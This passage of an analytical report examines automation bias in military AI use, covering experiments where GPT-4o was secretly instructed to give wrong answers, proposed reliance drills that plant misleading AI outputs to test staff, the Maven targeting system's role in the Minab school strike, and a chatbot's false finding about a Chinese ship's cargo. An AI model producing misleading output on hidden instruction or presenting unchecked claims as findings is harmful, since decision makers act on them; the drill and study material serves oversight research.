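The cadets faced an imaginary algorithm that offered one-word advice, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a real chatbot that gave a short explanation with each answer. In three experiments at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, 1,372 people answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

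In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 had access to it. They got 71.0% right when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so people with a wrong assistant did worse than people with none. The people with access were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not clearly fall as the assistant gave more wrong answers.

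Across all three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. When the assistant was set to be wrong in the first experiment, participants consulted it on 53% of the puzzles and followed it in 80% of those cases, so it misled them on about 42% of the puzzles.

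The second experiment tested time limits. Of 485 people, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. On a puzzle without the assistant, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. With the assistant, people under the limit followed wrong answers about as often as the others did (72.3% against 74.6%). Among those who resisted a wrong answer, roughly three in four found the right one without a limit, but only about three in ten did with 30 seconds. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers marked a puzzle wrong if time ran out.

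### Pay, feedback and seeing the machine fail

The third experiment comes closest to training. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. When the assistant was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. When it was right, they followed it slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%). Good training should have both effects, and this is the clearest example among these experiments.

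There is a less cheerful way to look at the same figures. Each participant also met one puzzle without the assistant.

| | No assistant | Assistant wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% right | 30.7% right | 11.7 |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% right | 45.5% right | 18.7 |

Each person had only one unaided puzzle, so the difference between 11.7 and 18.7 may be due to chance. But the table shows no sign that pay and feedback reduced the damage done by a faulty assistant. They made people try harder at everything, which also led them to catch more errors.

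Shaw and Nave gave participants pay and feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Pay alone may do little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on a later experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people reached without AI. The two experiments used different questions, so their results are only loosely comparable.

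If feedback produced the effect, it probably did so by letting people watch the assistant fail. Many courses only warn people that a system can fail, and none of these experiments compares such a warning with seeing the failures. The Wharton comparison group got neither, so the result supports giving people experience of failure but doesn't show that experience works better than a good briefing. The assistant was also wrong about half the time, which a person could discover within a few puzzles. Failures in service may be far rarer, so trainers would have to collect them and present them close together.

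In the puzzles, the assistant's wrong answer was always the one that people were inclined to give anyway. A machine error that matches a human hunch is likely to be the hardest kind to catch. This matters for targeting because a long steel mast on a truck looks like a launcher to people too.

### Courses about AI in general

Many people's first thought is to teach operators what AI is and how it works. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week US Navy robotics programme that included six modules on using AI. Trainees practised with simulated systems and learned how data affects a model, how to check its performance and how to recognise when it is failing. Two cohorts of 13 took the course, though eight people in the first cohort came from community colleges, not the Navy.

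Trainees did better on short quizzes after the modules than before them, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice. Neither cohort improved significantly on a general test of AI literacy, even though the researchers dropped obscure or outdated questions for the second cohort. The test included questions such as which research field is a branch of AI. The first cohort's result means little, because the paper reports in one place that three people took the final test and in another that 12 did.

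The competition at the end of the second course included questions about situations at work. In one, a model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue", and the trainee has to explain how this affects the model. Scores on these questions correlated more strongly with performance on two of the three other AI tasks than scores on the general test did. For the task of choosing and labelling images to train a classifier, the correlation was 0.61, against 0.43 for the general test. That comparison comes from ten people, and because nobody answered the scenario questions before the course, the scores cannot show that the course helped. No task required trainees to catch a running system's errors as they happened. Still, a force that certifies its operators with a general AI test may well be testing whether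 they know the terms rather than whether they can apply them.

### The reliance drill

A more direct approach is to plant errors and see who finds them. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a five-step drill that deliberately spoils an AI system's output to test whether people follow its advice when they would have done better on their own. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

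1. The organisers choose the errors. A blunder that anyone would notice tests nothing, and a trivial slip does no harm if it gets through. For military operators, Hunter and colleagues suggest a range, from mistakes that could kill to a slight overstatement of a harmless signal.
2. They assess the risk and choose the setting. An unannounced drill during normal work shows people's real habits but can hurt somebody, while a training room is safer and less realistic.
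3. They run the drill, either altering the output by hand or instructing a language model to mislead. With one such hidden instruction, GPT-4o mini confidently linked a heart sound to the wrong disorder. Operators have to find the errors by comparing the output with other data.
4. They check whether the drill did any harm, and debrief everyone who took part.
5. They act on the results, starting with a warning for a person who missed errors and moving on to a course if it keeps happening. If many people miss the same errors, the procedure needs to change.

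A user can get full marks in the basic drill by rejecting everything, because the drill scores only whether users report the planted mistakes. Hunter and colleagues recognise that people can also rely on AI too little, and they want future tests to measure that. This requires only a second column in the scoring, for sound recommendations that the user accepts. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 recommendations in an exercise, 20 with planted errors and 80 sound. The balanced score below averages the percentage of errors she rejects and the percentage of sound recommendations she accepts.

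| Analyst | Errors rejected (of 20) | Sound output rejected (of 80) | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 18 (90%) | 32 (40%) | (90 + 60) ÷ 2 = 75% |
| Ben | 14 (70%) | 4 (5%) | (70 + 95) ÷ 2 = 82.5% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 50% |

Ben has the better score, but he is not necessarily the better analyst for every job. Suppose that in service 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. At the same rates, Anna misses one of them and rejects 396 sound ones, while Ben misses three and rejects about 50. If each rejection leads to a five-minute second look, Anna's caution adds about 29 hours of checking and catches two more errors. That is well worth the time for a list of buildings to bomb next week, but an air defence crew with one minute to decide could not do the checks. The commander should therefore decide how much each kind of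 mistake matters before the drill, and trainers should report both columns along with the average.

Under the drill's definition, a person is over-reliant only if she would have done better without the machine, so some of her colleagues should work through the same cases unaided. If they cannot spot an error either, her miss is not evidence of over-reliance and should not count against her. The errors in the drill should also resemble the system's real ones. A language model told to be convincing may fail quite differently from an image classifier at dusk, so failures that testers have already found, such as Patriot's false missile tracks, would make better material.

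Drills in live work carry risks that no scoring can remove. The organisers may fail to stop a planted error before somebody acts on it, especially when time is short or the decision is irreversible. Staff can pass a false label up the chain in minutes, and several people then have to unlearn it. Hunter and colleagues add that staff may become anxious about being tricked, turn against good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. An operator who sees a strange output may also take it for another drill and ignore a real fault. For doctors answering patients' emails, Hunter and colleagues would accept live drills, with perhaps one spoiled draft in 1,000 and a block on sending it. For military command and control, they insist on a training environment, with long sessions to reproduce the strain of staying alert. That seems right, but soldiers in a training room expect something to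 go wrong, so the drill shows whether they can catch errors, not whether they would after three quiet weeks.

Nobody has yet shown that these drills work. Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial but had not run it when they published. It would divide about 150 medical students into three groups: one without AI, one with AI, and one with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback on them. The third Wharton experiment is somewhat encouraging because it gave people feedback after each answer, which is much of what a drill provides.

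### Operators as handlers

All of this training starts after engineers have finished building the system. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that this is too late. He compares military AI with the assault dogs that some units take into combat. A handler cannot see into her dog's mind, but she trusts it because she was there while it learned and has a sense of when it is about to misbehave. Wood argues that operators should come to know an AI system in the same way.

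The operator would take part in the system's training, where she would see the data it learns from, the mistakes it makes and how the engineers try to correct them. She would also try to trick or break it to learn its limits firsthand. In the field, she would decide whether conditions were suitable for using it and be accountable for the result. After a failure, she would help the technicians find the cause and have some say over any retraining.

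The part about breaking the system is the most persuasive, because an operator who spends a week giving a classifier pictures of drilling rigs and cranes, and blurred images taken at dusk, will probably see more failures than she would in years of service. She will also know what those failures look like on the screen.

Wood himself lists limits to the comparison with dogs. A fault in networked software can appear on many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistakes are its own. The warning signs also differ, because dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of bad data, a programming error or enemy jamming. Soldiers also grow fond of machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to fetch a robot, even though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

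A dog has one handler or a few, but a single model may serve thousands of analysts, who cannot all sit beside the engineers. A force could send a few operators from each unit to bring back examples of failures for training everyone else. But their colleagues would get the examples without the long acquaintance that Wood's argument depends on.

He expects handlers to develop reliable "gut feelings" about their systems as they get to know them, but that needs testing. He offers an argument, not an experiment, and the 1998 study in which experienced pilots missed more errors suggests the opposite. People's hunches improve when they find out whether they were right. Dog handlers find out at once, but an analyst whose recommendation is passed up the chain of command may never find out.

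### Teaching commanders to question the advice

A commander rarely sees the output itself, so practice at spotting bad labels is of limited use to her. But she can question the people who bring her the recommendation, and the experiments suggest that asking what they checked the output against is more useful than asking how sure they are. The Wharton participants grew more confident with an assistant that was wrong half the time. In the third experiment, confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right, but people were no less confident when the assistant was misleading them.

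Wharton Executive Education (2026), which trains managers, concludes from the experiments that the danger was deference to AI, not AI itself. But people whose assistant was right scored 25 points higher than people with no assistant. Commanders could easily take Wharton's lesson as advice to be suspicious, and those who habitually overrule good advice would lose that benefit. Training needs cases where the machine is right and the tired human analyst is wrong.

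Commanders also write the orders that govern how everyone else uses the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up, not from the operator's bias. Even an operator who does best in every drill has to follow those procedures. So a commander's course should cover the unit's own procedures and what happens to someone who stops the process and turns out to be wrong.

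An exercise for commanders could work like the operator's drill. The commander receives a recommendation to strike a launcher. Her staff know that the image was blurred but do not mention it unless asked, and the instructor notes whether she asks. In half of the runs, the recommendation is sound and the launcher will move within ten minutes, so delaying can also be a mistake. The West Point and Wharton results do not show how serving commanders would do. The cadets were in their early twenties and had never commanded anyone in war, and Kahn and colleagues want the next tests to include mid- and late-career officers.

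### Opaque systems and short deadlines

As the yard example showed, no such training can help an operator check information that the system does not show her. It also cannot give her more time when she has only ten seconds to check.

The West Point exercise contained an example of the first problem. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features, so no participant could work out whether the advice was right. The researchers sensibly left those rounds out when they measured automation bias, because a person who has no way to check the advice isn't showing bias. Training cannot supply the missing feature, but it can teach people to recognise when they are in this position and to say that they cannot confirm the target.

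Wood replies that trust has never required transparency. He argues that people trust dogs and colleagues without seeing into their minds, and that a system can earn trust in the same way by passing tests in many conditions. He also doubts that adding explanations to the software will solve the problem, since the explanations may be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research that partly supports this doubt. In that research, simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

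This is a fair answer for conditions that the handler and the system have met before. But Wood accepts that a new environment will always be a challenge, and in war the enemy tries to create one with decoys, jamming and unfamiliar vehicles. Operators will have learned to trust the system under other conditions, so their familiarity with it would help least when somebody is trying to fool it. An operator in that position needs a second sensor, or a display that shows when the image is unlike anything in the training data, and designers have to provide these.

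The 30-second limit at Wharton left people unable to replace a wrong answer with a right one, but it did not make them more willing to accept the wrong one. How much this matters depends on what the operator can do after rejecting an output. If the operator can safely send the image back or hold fire, rejecting the output is enough, and a practised hunch that something looks wrong may prevent a disaster. But a Patriot crew that sees a missile coming towards it may be killed if it holds fire.

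## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least 170 pupils were there, according to Just Security. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and US intelligence had roughly ten years to notice that it no longer did, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to question what its screen showed.

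Nearly everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, carried out the strike. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The investigators submitted their findings in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), but the military has not released them. In late November the US had still not acknowledged the strike, as Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) noted. Cooper came closest to acknowledging it when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

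The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation for which reporters interviewed officials directly involved in the inquiry. Many later articles repeat it, so their number adds little. (The staff officer in the yard example made that mistake when he counted one image as three sources.)

Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In March, The New York Times (2026) quoted Iranian officials as saying that at least 175 people died. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found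 reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI look through drone footage, much of which nobody had time to watch. Google worked on it first, and Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took it over after Google's employees protested. Palantir has since built a larger product around it, the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of input, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, for planners and commanders.

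Like the classifier in the yard example, some of Maven's AI makes a first pass through images and flags objects of interest so that analysts know where to look, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. The map outlines potential targets in yellow and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. Maven also helps with planning. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes staff clicking and dragging targets into a strike plan while the software suggests targets, priorities and munitions.

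Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven used at the time and that the Pentagon has since begun replacing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that such models are far from able to make targeting decisions. Neither account connects Claude to the school in particular.

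US policy requires people to select every target. Before they do, staff build a database of possible targets, turn it into a war plan, and write orders from that plan for the units that will strike. Defense One (2026) suggests that Maven speeds up at least some of these stages. Cooper has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency that analyses satellite images for the military, said Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

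A target can enter this process because a model has just detected something or because a record of it already exists. The distinction matters at Minab. In the yard, the model misread a truck, but nobody has reported that a model misread the school. An old record already listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and Centcom fed that record into Maven along with many others. So Maven's known trouble with detection probably had little to do with the strike. (US officials have said that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert where the weather changes the landscape.)

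The site then became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials have not said publicly whether the software or staff ranked it there.

### How the record stayed wrong

In 2013 the school building and the base stood in one compound. A wall had appeared between them by the end of 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis of satellite images cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). By 2017 the school had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

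In 2019 an American analyst noted the changes in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

The remark was in effect a fault report about data. It is not public whether the analyst knew that it would go no further. If the analyst expected a note in one tool to appear in the other, the analyst too had a mistaken mental model, seven years before anyone at Centcom made a similar mistake about Maven. A force planning training on a targeting system can easily forget analysts, because many of them never open it. They still need to know which of their notes reach the system and whom to call about those that do not.

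The New York Times reported that the imagery used for targeting was about seven years old, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that it did not show the school. But the walls, the pitch and the painted playground were all there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown signs of a school that people expecting a naval base missed. Newer images would solve the first problem, but the second needs training in how to read images, or a colleague who looks at them without having seen the label.

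The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. In 2020, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, criticised long-standing deficiencies. According to The Decoder, target records for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

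In July, CNN claimed, according to Straight Arrow News, that the targeting systems did carry warnings that some of the Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

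That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody knew the record was out of date. But a commander who sees a warning that a record is old still doesn't know that the target is a school. The warning's value also depends on how many records carried one, which nobody has published. If 600 of 1,000 targets had the warning, a commander would learn little from seeing it on the next one, but if only 20 had it, ignoring it would be much harder to defend.

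### What Centcom's staff expected

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not say why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows its software caused the strike.

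Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government remains mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven, and that users of such tools often understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Few analysts will ever read the contract. They learn what a system does by using it and from colleagues.

Maven combines 150 inputs, so someone could easily have assumed that it checks them against each other, but displaying two sources side by side is a different task. The blue outlines may also mislead. An analyst who sees no blue outline on a building can easily conclude that it is not a school, when she knows only that the data does not record a school there.

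The military's software for spotting such changes may also have caused confusion. Albergotti's sources describe computer vision that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. But reviewers commonly asked for that comparison only after noticing something odd, and people with old information had no reason to notice anything odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it at Minab. An analyst who had seen the tool work on another target might well have assumed that it ran on every target.

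If the officials are right, the people at fault at Centcom expected a warning and took its absence as reassurance, which is an error of omission. Drills with false labels would not have prepared them to notice that the warning had never come. The experiments at West Point and Wharton tested a different kind of error, by measuring whether people would reject a wrong answer.

A plain statement of limits could have. The table sets out what such a statement, or a short course, would have had to correct.

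| What a user might have assumed | What seems to have been the case in February 2026 | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Maven warns me if a record is out of date | Palantir says this was not its responsibility, and added such a check only after the strike | Look up when somebody last reviewed the record and when the image was taken |
| If another analyst had doubts, I would see them | The 2019 remark was in a tool with no link to the target database | Search the other tools, or ask whoever covers that area |
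| The software compares old and new images of every site | Reviewers apparently had to request the comparison | Request it for every building on the list |
| Several people have already confirmed this target | They probably all relied on the same record | Ask what each of them looked at |

The last row matters most for commanders. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that confidence in the target's military classification stayed high as it passed from analysts to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. None of them seems to have had an independent reason for that confidence, but the label, which had once been correct, became more convincing as each person passed it on.

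Palantir had people who could have explained the software's limits. The company employs several former senior officers, some of whom work at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, keeping the software running. Nobody has said publicly whether they also taught users what it could not do, or whether anyone at Centcom was supposed to. A contract that makes the government responsible for the data should also require someone in the government to tell users who is responsible for it.

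A unit could test for this mistake with a version of the reliance drill. The trainer takes a list of 200 real but retired targets and changes ten records to describe what stood on each site fifteen years ago. The software does not flag the changes, so staff who wait for an alarm will pass all ten. The exercise will then show their commander how much the unit depends on a check that nobody is making. The trainer should also score how many sound targets the staff hold back, for the reasons given earlier.

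### A thousand targets in a few days

Operators who know what to check also need time to check it. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow shortened the time for finalising the targets. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, according to The New Indian Express, so staff had to assess and approve the list within days. Investigators said that preparing target lists took hours in past conflicts, and that Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

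Even a very good list of that length will contain mistakes. If 99.9% of the records were correct, one in a thousand would still be wrong. The time saved in preparing the list helps only if staff use it to look for those errors, but Centcom appears to have used it for more targets.

Several later checks could have caught the error. Human reviewers normally look at planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Intelligence staff can also check that the information behind a target is accurate, an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called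 targeting a moribund career field and recalled that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Hawley made a similar complaint about Patriot, saying that the Army bought automation and let the expertise around it decline.

The Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm. The Biden administration built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. Staff fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts. No one on Centcom's team reviewed the Minab site, which officials blamed on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's review had become routine but was not compulsory.

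If Centcom had wanted that review for 1,000 targets in three days, one adviser working twelve hours a day would have had about two minutes per target. Ten advisers would have had about 22 minutes per target, long enough to look at a recent image and search for the address.

It is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school, but it seems more likely to have done so than most of the other checks. The lawyers and commanders started from the record, which listed the school building as "military". A civilian-harm adviser maps who lives, works and studies around a target, so even an adviser who believed the record would have had good reason to study the playground fewer than 100 yards from the naval base. One former Pentagon official, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, called the strike a natural result of the staff cuts, but no one can show that while the investigation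 stays secret.

### Old databases or reliance on AI

In their first explanations, in March, officials blamed people. They said Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Gizmodo, unnamed officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he wrote that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple web search would have revealed the school.

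This reading explains the origin of the error well. The false record existed before Centcom began using the Maven Smart System in its planning, people failed to correct it, and the software passed it on. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was also high on Centcom's list, so a slower staff working on paper might also have put the Minab compound in the first wave.

The claim that AI would have avoided the error is weaker. Centcom already had AI in the middle of its targeting process, and the process did not catch the error. A model that could compare images or search the web would have helped only if someone had used it to check this building. Nobody has published a test of how often such a model recognises that a building has been converted into a school, or how often it mistakes a barracks with a football pitch for one.

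The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said that people relied on Maven to catch the false record. They did not say that AI created it, and their account fits the March one. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. In the terms used here, this was an integration failure. Staff can correct a data error such as a stale record, but each group at Centcom seems to have thought that some other person or program was checking.

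It is still uncertain how much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. To show that it mattered, investigators would need evidence that particular reviewers skipped a check because they thought Maven had already made it. The officials' phrase "relied too much" implies something like that, but no published account gives an example. Reviewers may instead have skipped checks because they had no time. By Jovchevski and colleagues' reasoning about Lavender, the fault would then lie with whoever set the schedule, not with automation bias. CNN's sources also support this explanation, since a commander who sees that a record is out of date and approves the strike to save time has not been misled by software.

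Everyone who has spoken also has something to protect, since Palantir sells the system and officers may prefer to blame a program, or a rushed order from Washington, rather than their own review. The full investigation could settle some of this by showing who opened the Minab record in February 2026, what was on the screen, and whether that included a warning.

### The changes to Maven, and who heard about them

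Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source material, such as public information about activity around a site. Centcom has tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many outdated records the checks had missed.

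Within seven months, Palantir built the check that some Centcom staff thought they already had. This suggests that their expectation was reasonable for a system of this kind, although it was wrong about the one they were using. It doesn't prove that the old version was faulty, since a company may add a feature that nobody had ordered.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. When it flags a school that the record lists as a base, a person has to change the record, or the next planner who uses the database will find the same mistake. The 2019 remark did not lead to that change. No public account identifies who is now responsible for these corrections or how long they have to make them.

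No one has said publicly how users learned of these changes, either. Centcom and Palantir have released no change notice, and the reporting on the new features mentions no course, exercise or new qualification. The military may well have trained people privately, since it rarely publishes such material, but there is no public evidence that it did.

A notice to users matters more now than it did before the strike. In February, a user who trusted Maven to spot stale records was wrong. Now she is partly right, so the absence of a warning will reassure her more, even in cases the new check cannot handle. For example, a school that opened last month in a rented house may have no playground, sign or web page. Palantir's marketing may add to the effect, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now puts the protection of civilians at the centre of what it offers.

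In the Minab case, a date in large type beside the word "military", showing when somebody last looked at the building, would have been more useful than a label identifying AI-made content. The agency that analyses satellite images already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. But people wrote the false record about Minab, so a label of that kind would not have helped much. It would have marked the record as human work, and some readers would have trusted it more.

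The notice should also describe how well the new check performs. Centcom could measure this by running the check on old records that analysts have since corrected, because the right answers are known. If it catches 80 of 100 converted buildings, users should learn that it misses one in five and see pictures of the 20 it missed.

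## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship

A label for AI-made content would have helped little at Minab, where people wrote the false record. It might have helped more later that spring, when an analyst's chatbot produced a false finding that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to stop and board the ship, and aircraft were reportedly in the air before officials examined the intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

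Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their article relies on anonymous sources, and other accounts derive from it. Some of the claims have more support than others. According to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian retelling, four people described preparations for an operation, two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were airborne. Only one called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's guess, and the prediction in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident seems safer.

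### From the manifest to the aircraft

The chain began when Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave this intelligence to a chatbot, according to Ynetnews. Nobody has said whether the analyst saw the manifest itself.

The chatbot combined what it was given with open sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions), and misidentified the material on board. The analyst could see the question, the answer and the original reporting. Whether the analyst could also open the intercepts behind the answer depends on the tool, which CNN could not identify. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, as one possibility. A public chatbot cannot search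 government databases, so either the tool had access to a classified network or the analyst pasted secrets into a commercial product. A former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the government's tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the type of tool may have made little difference to accuracy.

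It is also unclear whether the analyst could have noticed the error. If the reporting named the goods in plain words, the analyst already had evidence that the chatbot was wrong. If it gave only a part number or a trade name, the analyst may have asked the chatbot because they did not recognize the entry, in which case they could not have judged the answer either.

The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The report did not include the conversation with the chatbot, so readers could not see what the analyst had asked or how firmly the chatbot had answered. Apparently nothing obvious showed them that software had identified the cargo. Staff used the report to plan the interception, and the aircrews and the boarding party worked from that plan.

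Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report again and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's story does not explain how they discovered this. Trainers would want to know, although the discovery may have been luck. If a staff officer found the claim odd and telephoned the analyst, the military should teach other officers to do the same. If a rule required a second look before any boarding, other commands could copy it.

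### What the standard format hid

A chatbot's answer is recognizable because the question sits above it, the tone is chatty, and it may include a hedge such as "this could indicate". An officer who received a screenshot of one would probably ask whether anyone had checked it. The second use of AI removed all of those signs, though the analyst may have thought of it as just typing.

The standard format also suggested that the report's writer had read the sources, which is no longer a safe inference. Officers learn over a career to make it when they see the usual headings and flat official prose, because until recently it was hard to produce such a document without reading the sources. Rushed or careless analysts often left gaps and muddled sentences. AI can write equally tidy paragraphs whether the analyst spent two days or two minutes on the sources.

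Ynetnews says decision makers are used to treating the format as reliable, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, infers that it made the flawed analysis look conventional. Nobody has quoted a reader saying that the format persuaded them. A claim about Chinese nuclear cargo in the middle of a war over Iran's nuclear programme might have caused alarm even in an informal note. But alarm is a reason to check, and people would have checked an informal note sooner.

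### From "could be" to "is"

Even an honest report loses some of its uncertainty as it moves up the chain of command, because superiors want short answers and people cut the qualifications first. A hypothetical version of the ship case shows that this can happen even when each person changes the report only slightly.

- The reporting: "The manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps. An intercepted call, partly inaudible, mentions pumps and a buyer in Iran."
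- The chatbot: "The cargo is consistent with equipment for enriching uranium."
- The intelligence report: "The vessel is assessed to be carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme."
- The commander's briefing: "Chinese ship carrying nuclear weapons components."

Vacuum pumps are useful for both enriching uranium and packing food, so their presence is consistent with either use. The last line, however, no longer mentions food packing. Nobody lied, and the person who wrote the briefing barely changed the sentence they were working from.

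Suppose there is a 90% chance that the intercepted call concerns this ship, a 70% chance, if so, that the pumps are a type suited to enrichment, and a 60% chance, if both are true, that a weapons programme is the buyer. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%, so the briefing is probably wrong. A reader who sees "likely" beside each step may still think the conclusion is likely.

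Some of the news coverage similarly attributes claims to more sources than other reports do. One source told CNN that the ship was not an isolated case of AI producing false intelligence, but The Maritime Executive wrote that "CNN's sources" said comparable errors had happened before. Ynetnews attributes the details about the boarding party and the airborne aircraft to all four sources, while Novosti attributes each detail to two.

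One remedy is for every summary to state where its evidence is weakest. "Chinese ship may be carrying pumps usable for enrichment; type and buyer unconfirmed" is about twice as long as the briefing line above and takes a few seconds more to read, but a commander who reads it knows to ask about the pump type and the buyer.

### What three checks would have caught, and what they cost

The times below are rough estimates for a case like this one.

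| Check | What it would have caught | Likely cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
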